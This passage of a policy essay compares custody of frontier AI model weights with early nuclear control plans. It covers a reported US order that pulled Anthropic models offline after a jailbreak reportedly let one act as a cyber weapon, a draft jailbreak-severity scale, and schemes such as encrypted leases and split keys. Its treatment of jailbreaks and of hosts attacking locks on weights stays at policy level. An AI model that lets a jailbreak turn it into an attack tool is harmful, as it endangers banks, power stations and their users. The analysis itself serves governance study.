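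OpenAI was the next company affected. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The preview began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it included around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite the one the company thought best. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

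OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes this, because OpenAI agreed only two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the order had made approval compulsory in practice. This is convincing, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its best products within hours doesn't need an explicit threat to make it cooperate. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it.

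A review before release does not have to be secret. RUSI points out that published articles of the European Union's AI Act give its AI Office the power to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. Developers covered by the Act can find out in advance what officials may ask for.

### The case for and against the order

Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic cared more about keeping its product on sale than about safety. This argument deserves some weight. Anthropic earned money from Fable and was judging its own safeguards, which it expected somebody to defeat eventually. An official who believed somebody had now done so might reasonably have risked a mistaken shutdown of some weeks rather than an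 attack on banks or power stations.

Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with so many users, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Other critics objected to the procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and reported finding no explanation of why the government had singled out Anthropic. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk". The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but that suspicion would have been easier to dismiss if the government had published its reasons.

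On the public evidence, the critics have the better case about this order. Few of them deny that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. In an essay earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block releases, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

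Such a power needs a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on four considerations:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily an attacker could discover the technique.

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0, regardless of its other features. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect it. The scientists of 1946 reasoned similarly when they said that the danger of denatured fuel depended on whether its holder already had a separation plant.

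The Amazon technique would score very low on this scale if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. Anthropic drew up the scale after its dispute with the government and would benefit from a low score, so the scale would be more credible if an independent body applied it.

### What a recall can and can't do

The order worked as a recall. Within hours, nobody in the world could use either model, and the shutdown was just as easy to reverse. No owner could have recalled leased fuel or published weights this way.

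The recall could not undo any help Fable had already given or remove the same abilities from other companies' models. It was also much broader than the problem. The reported danger came from certain requests about software, but the order restricted access by nationality. A Canadian lawyer lost access, while an American hacker would have kept it if Anthropic had been able to distinguish users by nationality. A narrower remedy was available, because Anthropic's system could already pass risky requests to Opus 4.8. For a few weeks, it might have passed on all security requests while Fable kept handling the rest. Some attackers would have disguised their requests, but hospitals and law firms could have kept using Fable.

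The government did all this without handling the weights, because it had power over the company that held them. Security measures that protect weights from thieves don't protect users against such an order, because the provider itself carries it out. Unlike the Authority in the 1946 plan, Mythos's custodian was a private company subject to one country's laws. Most of that country's allies learned of the decision when their access stopped.

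### The reaction abroad

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown around the G7 summit in June as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, a news site. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock had announced plans for a fully sovereign model, and RUSI expects the cut-off to encourage more such projects.

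Developers elsewhere saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe three of them:

- Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware, whatever the country.
- Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, based on Alibaba's Qwen.
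- Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the order. Large models take too long to train for the order to have produced GLM-5.2, though it may well have changed the timing and the advertising. They also report that Chinese open models rose from less than 2 per cent of the traffic on one large marketplace in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of the use of its top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came from low prices and had begun long before June.

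They argue more broadly that denying people access weakens the country that does it. Customers who learn that American models can be withdrawn overnight look for alternatives, and the most available ones are Chinese. They add that a ban on foreigners would exclude most of the engineers at leading American laboratories, where up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But as Rozenshtein pointed out, even a smaller loss could have removed some of the people needed to repair Fable's safeguards.

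Graylin and Rosenwasser also reject the nuclear comparison, writing that a commercial model "is not enriched uranium". They argue that a government can lock away uranium without consequences, but not a model that hundreds of millions of people have come to depend on. This is a good point about the consequences of a recall, but Mythos was physically easier to lock away than uranium because Anthropic had never given out the model itself.

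A customer who switches from Anthropic's API to a provider in another country only changes which government can cut them off. China has since drafted its own AI export rules. Downloading open weights removes the risk, so a bank in Frankfurt might accept a model some months behind the best, but it would then have to maintain its own safeguards.

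## Who would hold the models under an international agreement

Under the 1946 plan, an international body would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The United Nations commission later described this body as a trustee for the member states. Companies own today's strongest AI models, and each company must obey its own country's government, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. An international agreement could transfer the weights to a different holder, or leave them with the companies and change the rules for access. Either way, countries without the weights would want some assurance about ownership or supply, and nuclear negotiators have tried both kinds.

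### Euratom's ownership on paper

Six West European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 after two years of hard bargaining over its powers. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French delegation wanted Euratom to own fissile materials and control their supply. The French argued that a monopoly would give everyone access without discrimination and make it possible to control how people used them.

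France got Community ownership of nuclear materials, at least on paper. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) the property of the Community. But Article 87 gives whoever properly acquires them an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards and a few other duties. The Community keeps an account of the materials' value, and the holder takes any gain or loss. A power company in France or Germany therefore pays for its fuel, uses it up and sells the electricity, much as it would if it owned the fuel.

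When Britain left, the companies that already had the right to use the nuclear material on British territory became its owners in place of the Community, and no fuel had to move. The Community owns only material under its safeguards, which exempt material for defence, so its ownership did not stop France from testing a bomb in 1960.

Euratom's real influence comes from its inspectors and its Supply Agency. The agency has an exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. A treaty could likewise declare that the weights of all advanced models belong to humanity and leave the files where they are. This would change very little unless the new owner could also inspect the companies or decide whom they served.

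### Spent fuel at Bushehr

Russia supplies fuel to Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, under terms that resemble a lease. Bellona, an environmental group, describes a Russian leasing scheme in which Russia takes back a customer's spent fuel and deals with the waste. Iran wanted to be paid for returning the fuel, which delayed the agreement by two years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Bellona found it odd that Russia would have to pay to get its own fuel back. The two governments signed in early 2005. Arms Control Today's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences* reports that the United States then dropped its long opposition to the plant because the deal helped address its fear that Iran would extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

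The fresh fuel arrived in 2007 and 2008, and the International Atomic Energy Agency kept it under seal until Iran loaded it into the reactor. Iran had to send the spent fuel back as soon as it was safe to transport, according to NTI. The reactor joined the grid in 2011. In 2026, the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said that 210 tonnes of spent fuel were at the plant (The Moscow Times, *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant*, 2026). Little or none of the spent fuel seems to have gone back, because 210 tonnes is about as much as a reactor of this type would have produced since 2011 (The Moscow Times, *Another Russia Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War*, 2026).

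Spent fuel of this kind is a little under 1 per cent plutonium, so 210 tonnes probably contain enough for about 200 bombs, at 8 kilograms each. The Moscow Times considers this use very unlikely, because reactor-grade plutonium suits weapons poorly and Iran would need a complex plant to extract it. The second reason is much stronger than the first, because the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. When Russia and Iran signed their agreement in 2005, Arms Control Today noted that Iran had no known extraction plant but had done related experiments. Inspectors also account for the fuel. The protection therefore comes from inspection and the lack of an extraction plant, and Russia's right to the fuel adds little while the fuel stays in Iran.

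More than 700 Russian specialists were at Bushehr when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. By April Rosatom, the plant's supplier, planned to keep at most 50 volunteers there. The consultants of 1946 had counted on visiting engineers to notice a diversion early, but a war can drive engineers out just when other countries most want to know what is happening to the fuel. In July the non-proliferation specialist Henry Sokolski was still calling for the spent fuel to be removed, according to Exchange Monitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards*.

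Russia's promise of fuel was also meant to leave Iran with no good reason to enrich uranium, but Iran kept enriching it. A government that wants the option of a bomb, or doesn't want to depend on one supplier, won't give up its own enrichment plant because someone offers it fuel. The offer may still have been useful to other governments, since it made Iran's stated reasons for enriching harder to believe.

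### A reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from it if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply, it can't find another seller and it meets the agency's safeguards conditions. The agency set these conditions in advance, so a supplier in a dispute with a country can't block its access to the reserve. Buyers don't have to give up enriching uranium themselves. No country drew on the reserve in the five years after it was stocked in 2019, perhaps because the ordinary market worked well enough.

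The uranium is stored in Kazakhstan, which guards it. If Kazakhstan seized the uranium, it would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb. This arrangement is the closest the world has come to the owner proposed in 1946. Because the store holds only denatured material, other countries need to trust the host much less than if it held plutonium.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) mentions both this reserve and the Atomic Development Authority as possible inspirations for an international AI body. An agency could keep a model ready for countries whose usual provider had cut them off. But a model may fall behind within months, while uranium keeps for decades, so the agency would need a steady supply of new models from the same companies whose refusals it was insuring against. It would also need enough idle chips to serve a whole country at short notice.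 Since the weights wouldn't be denatured, a host that seized them could use them immediately.

### Five ways to hold the weights

Proposals for AI range from a promise by the present custodians to a lock that no single country can open.

| Arrangement | Who can cut off whom | Whom the others must trust | What outsiders can check | What happens if the agreement collapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
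| National custody, with access promised to allies | The custodian's government can cut off every ally | That government | Whether access works today | The custodian keeps the models and the allies may lose access |
| An agency checks access rules while companies keep the weights | Governments can cut off users, and the agency can withdraw a country's certificate | The companies, their governments and the inspectors | Large computing sites, security and access records, but not whether a secret copy exists | The companies keep the models |
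| A joint laboratory holds the weights | The members can cut off a user by whatever vote they have agreed | The host government and the staff | Most of the laboratory's work, since members have people inside | The host country probably gets the models |
| Weights abroad under the provider's lock | The provider can stop renewing the key | The host not to break the lock, and the provider to renew the key | Whether the approved software is running | The host has a locked copy and as long as it likes to attack it |
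| Weights that run only with several states' consent | Enough states acting together can stop everyone | The developer not to have kept a copy | Whether each state has given its consent | Nobody can run the model unless enough states still cooperate |

### Access promised to allies

An American promise of access would be the easiest to arrange, because the weights would stay where they are. The United States already has a programme to sell its allies packages of AI equipment, tools and models. Participating companies get faster export licences and priority for government credit. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models at the G7 summit in June, days after the order against Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order showed the programme's strategy no longer mattered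 to the people making decisions.

Ball may be too pessimistic, since the government lifted the order within three weeks. But allies have less protection than Iran had in its agreement with Russia. Custody protects the provider well against a broken promise, while leaving the customer to bear the whole loss. When someone breaks a fuel agreement, the customer may still have several years' fuel, but an ally that loses API access has no model to run.

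A treaty could make the promise firmer by listing the permitted grounds for a cut-off, requiring some weeks' notice and exempting hospitals and power companies. A government could still break the promise in a crisis, but it would have to do so openly, and its allies would have some time to prepare if it honoured the notice period. Having several custodians in different countries would help more, because a bank that can switch from an American model to a French one doesn't have to rely so heavily on either government.

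### An agency that checks the companies

An agency could leave the weights with companies and check how the companies guard them and which customers they serve. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues chose this division partly to keep international inspectors away from industrial secrets. Governments with leading laboratories might otherwise fear that some inspectors were collecting those secrets for a rival.

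If a country let its AI companies serve powerful models without checking customers' identity, the organisation could withdraw that country's certificate. Other members would then refuse to import products containing the country's AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips. The agreement could also require each member to write these penalties into its own law as a condition of keeping its certificate. This would remove the usual need for governments to act together to punish a violation, since the penalties would apply unless governments jointly stopped them.

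That would put real pressure on a small country. It would work less well against the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity, because members would have to give up many of the best models to punish it. Like Euratom's ownership, the proposal also covers only civilian uses, so it leaves out models that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

Inspectors would find it much easier to check computers than model weights. Belfield suggests a register of advanced chips, random audits of who has them, and reports on how data centres use them. An auditor could send a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. A late answer would show only that the chip was in use, possibly for an unreported training run. Belfield would allow only countries that accept oversight to import the best chips. Inspectors could also open test accounts to see whether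 a provider turns away the people it is supposed to refuse, and compare the access records with the agreed rules. But nobody can inspect every hard drive in a country, so a certificate could not guarantee that the registered copy of a model was the only one.

Diplomats also tend to agree on standards slowly. Ho and colleagues warn that one year's most advanced models may be outdated and widely available the next. A treaty that named particular models would soon cover the wrong ones, so an agency might do better to write general tests for danger and let a small technical staff apply them.

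### A laboratory with several owners

Ho and colleagues also describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop advanced models or buy access to them, then share access more widely. It could price access for poorer countries and offer membership to governments that accepted safety rules. Its experts would also learn early about dangerous abilities and could use the models to repair flaws in power grids and other vital systems.

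This is closer to the 1946 plan, because the joint body could hold the weights itself. Belfield's version would start with a pilot project led by the United States and its allies, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. That order may be realistic, since allies find it easier to share secrets. But China would see its rivals combine their efforts for several years before anyone offered it terms, and a rival is unlikely to consider a plan fair if it locks in another country's lead. Hatz reports that a study by Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

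Staffing would be another difficulty. The 1946 consultants wanted the Authority to recruit from many countries, and suggested that part of the United Nations oversee it much as committees of the US Congress oversee American agencies. Staff from ten countries would make it hard for one government to misuse a nuclear plant secretly. They would provide the same check in an AI laboratory, but would also give ten governments a chance to recruit an insider, who might be able to take a model's weights home, as no one could with a reactor. The laboratory could reduce this risk by letting most of its staff, like its customers, use the model only through an interface.

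The laboratory's members would face the same trade-off over access. Ho and colleagues point out that the laboratory would have to share its technology widely to be useful, but broad use makes it harder to prevent imitation and protect the weights. Sharing through an API would limit this risk but leave a poor country dependent on the laboratory instead of a company, though the country would at least have a vote.

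### Weights abroad under the provider's lock

A country that wants to run a model on its own soil could host the weights in encrypted form. The provider would keep control through the chips, using the kind of protected processing area that RAND's experts favoured for laboratories:

1. The provider sends the encrypted weights to the host's data centre.
2. A chip there sends the provider a signed report of the software it is running.
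3. If the software is the approved version, the provider sends a key that works only inside the chip's protected area and only for a fixed time, such as 30 days.
4. The provider renews the key if the host keeps to the terms.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes related technology to make wide distribution of open models safer, including chips that prove what software they are running and checks on the chips' location. This technology suits a lease just as well. The approved software would stop when the key expired, so the provider wouldn't need the model file back at the end of the lease, whereas Russia has no such way to end Iran's use of the fuel at Bushehr.

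The host would gain some privacy and some time. A health ministry could keep its requests in its own data centre. The provider's filters could run inside the protected area, where the host couldn't remove them, and report only the number of suspicious requests. A key that lasted a year would give the host that long to find another supplier after a dispute, but it would also let a hostile host keep using the model for a year after the provider had decided to withdraw it. The two sides would therefore have to negotiate how long the key lasted.

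The security of this arrangement depends on the lock. Shevlane called structured access on other people's machines an uphill struggle, and a government has better laboratories than most customers. It could take the chips apart or look for a mistake in the software, and a single success would give it the complete model, with no denaturant to slow it down. The consultants of 1946 would lease even research fuel only in denatured form, so by their standard a lock alone would not be enough for a model that could help to start an epidemic. A lock alone seems more reasonable for a moderately dangerous model, or for a host the provider already trusts. It would also do nothing about copies of open weights that people already run on older chips without such a lock.

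### A key divided among states

The United States faced a related problem with its nuclear weapons, since someone might seize one and use it without permission. It fitted the weapons with coded locks called permissive action links. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked. They quote the American official Jason Matheny, who said that countries need an equivalent for AI.

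Klyman and Piliero don't propose dividing the key to a model among states, but cryptographers have known how to divide a key since the 1970s. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each of three states one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two states can draw the line through their points and read off the secret where *x* is 0. A single state learns nothing, because lines through its one point can lead to any number at all. With a more complicated curve, the secret can require three states, or ten. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a special kind of arithmetic.)

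The states would have to choose how many of them must agree to unlock the model. If any *k* of the *n* states can unlock it, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can keep it locked by refusing.

| States needed out of five | How many could conspire to run it secretly | How many can block its use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to *n* + 1, so making a secret conspiracy harder also makes obstruction easier. If all five must agree, each has a veto, and vetoes were one of the issues that divided Baruch and Gromyko. A state that expected the other four to outvote it might not join under a three-out-of-five rule, though that otherwise seems a sensible compromise.

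A machine that has received the complete key can decrypt the weights, so someone who controls that machine might copy them. The states could reduce this risk by never putting all the weights in one place. A model's layers run in sequence, so three countries could each run a third of them and pass the intermediate results to the next. Any of the three could stop the model by switching off its part.

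This would be slow, because every token would have to pass through all three countries. If the sites were in Virginia, Geneva and Singapore, the round trip would be about 33,000 kilometres. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each token would take at least 0.17 seconds, and a user would get at most about six tokens a second. That is roughly as fast as people read, which would be good enough for a doctor with a question but very slow for a team of AI agents writing software. A country with a third of the layers might also try to train replacements for the rest, probably for less than the cost of a whole new model.

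Dividing control works only if nobody has a complete copy of the weights. Whoever trained the model had one at some point, and can't prove that they deleted every copy. The states could train a new model together in divided form, under inspection from the start, but this would be slower and more expensive than ordinary training. If they succeeded, a breakdown of the agreement would be less dangerous than under any other arrangement in the comparison, because most of the states would be left with parts that were useless alone.

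### Spreading the plants

The consultants of 1946 thought their agreement might fail, so they planned to spread out the Authority's plants and stocks. They wanted the charter to specify where the plants would go, to create a "strategic balance" among nations. All the big plants were then in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* observed that other countries could therefore rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on their own secret projects. Countries without leading AI models are in a similar position today.

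Under this plan, a seizure would have given other countries a warning and time to respond. The consultants thought it very important for such warnings to be "clear, simple, and vivid".

Spreading copies of a model's weights would keep the balance among governments but lose the warning and the delay. If five countries each held the model, none would gain an exclusive advantage by seizing its copy. But a government could secretly copy the file months before breaking with the agreement, then use the model without limits from the day it broke. Each additional site would also give thieves another target. If each site had a 2 per cent risk of theft a year (an invented figure), ten sites would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one theft in any given year. That balance wouldn't help if the thief were a terrorist group with no territory or power stations to protect.

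Chips are better to spread among countries than model weights. A government that seizes a data centre gets only the chips in it, and other countries can see the seizure. Belfield argues that advanced AI depends on large, visible and expensive sites, and that many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies. The specialised goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. An agreement could therefore balance data centres among countries and keep the weights in as few places as possible.

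The world is far from such a balance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of only 30 countries that host public cloud centres with the chips AI needs. Chips also age within a few years, while a nuclear plant can run for decades, so the parties would have to keep rebuilding the balance. A data centre that runs an approved model can also train a new one, which makes it a dangerous plant in the 1946 plan's sense of the term.

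The early years would be the hardest. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have the plants on its territory and be "in a favorable position". Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion. An AI agreement signed today would also start with most of the computers in the United States, and other countries would have to believe that it intended to give up part of its lead.

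### Two definitions of an export

Any agreement would have to define when a model crosses a border. The American order of June 2026 treated foreigners' use of Mythos and Fable as an export, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's machines.

A government could instead regulate possession, by requiring a licence to install a restricted model overseas but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. American officials earlier took a similar view when they treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

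| What the provider does | Under the American order | Under a rule based on possession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers a foreign customer from machines at home | Needs a licence for the named models | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model in a foreign data centre | Needs a licence | Within the controls |

A rule based on possession fits the idea of custody better, because a model kept at home can still be withdrawn, while one installed abroad may be lost for good. The American definition is based on use. That makes sense if the main fear is what a customer can do with the model's answers, since a hacker who gets a working exploit doesn't need the weights.

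A definition based on possession would probably be the easier starting point for an agreement between the United States and China, because officials can check where a company has installed a model much more easily than they can check the nationality of everyone who types a question. Other rules would have to deal with distillation and harmful answers. Foreign customers could still be cut off, since an export law that leaves out API access doesn't oblige a company to provide it. Hosting a model abroad under a lock would do most for customers who fear being cut off, but it would need a licence under either definition.

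### Whether restriction backfires

Some critics think restricting access makes people less safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that when people can't get a good model legitimately, they use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign clouds or turn to providers with weaker oversight. It cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. It also cites an American case against smugglers of restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million.

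These examples show people evading restrictions, but they don't show that the restrictions increased the total danger. An employee who secretly uses a public chatbot may leak company data, but the chatbot's provider can still see and filter the requests. Chip controls can slow most buyers down even if some chips are smuggled. The argument is strongest against a ban that offers people no alternative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where somebody can audit them. A provider can offer that while keeping the weights, so this criticism largely supports generous access.

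Dependence on other countries' models is a harder problem. Axios reports that leaders at the G7 summit talked a great deal about "tech sovereignty" but knew they couldn't rely only on their own countries' models. A government that has seen an ally's access disappear overnight has a good reason to pay for a national model, even a worse one. If ten governments do so, ten more sets of weights will need guarding, and some of the new developers may publish theirs.

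Firm promises, several suppliers and a share in a joint laboratory would all weaken this motive, and so will cost. Belfield expected in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 might need hundreds of billions of dollars and a data centre using five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. Few countries could afford that, but many could afford to adapt an open model that was some months old. Iran's enrichment programme shows that a government may pay heavily for independence even when offered a cheaper supply. An agreement could probably persuade most countries not to race for the best model, but it is much less likely to persuade them to have no model of their own.

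### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Other critics, such as Horowitz and Kahn (2025) in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear comparison altogether, for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology matters mostly for weapons and supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has no ingredient like plutonium that a group of countries can withhold, since chips are smuggled, rivals learn to make them and better methods reduce the need for them. And even an old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas an AI model's value rises gradually with its quality. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to copy standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

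Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has firm lines between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. They also count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. In 1946, governments controlled the whole nuclear field. Zaidi and Dafoe think the early nuclear period is worth studying, but they also note that nuclear tests are easier to detect, the danger of a bomb is easier to understand, and everyone in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

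Most of these differences are real, and several count directly against an Atomic Development Authority for AI. But the claim about firm lines is too strong. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and a power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product. The 1946 consultants had to draw their line by judging how long a diversion would take. Drawing a line between AI models would require the same kind of judgment, with less physics to rely on.

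Hatz replies to the critics that comparing two very different things can still be useful, because it can teach us that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Denaturing is a good example, because asking what plays the part of uranium-238 in an AI model shows why somebody has to guard the weights.

The certification scheme that the critics prefer also shares a difficulty with the nuclear proposals. Trager and colleagues modelled it largely on civil aviation, in which countries can refuse flights from places that don't meet the common standard. The scheme doesn't need an international owner or a scarce ingredient, but governments would have to be able to tell which models are dangerous enough to require custody, and to keep revising that threshold as AI gradually improves. The consultants of 1946 foresaw the same difficulty with nuclear activities and left it to the negotiators, who never got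 to it.
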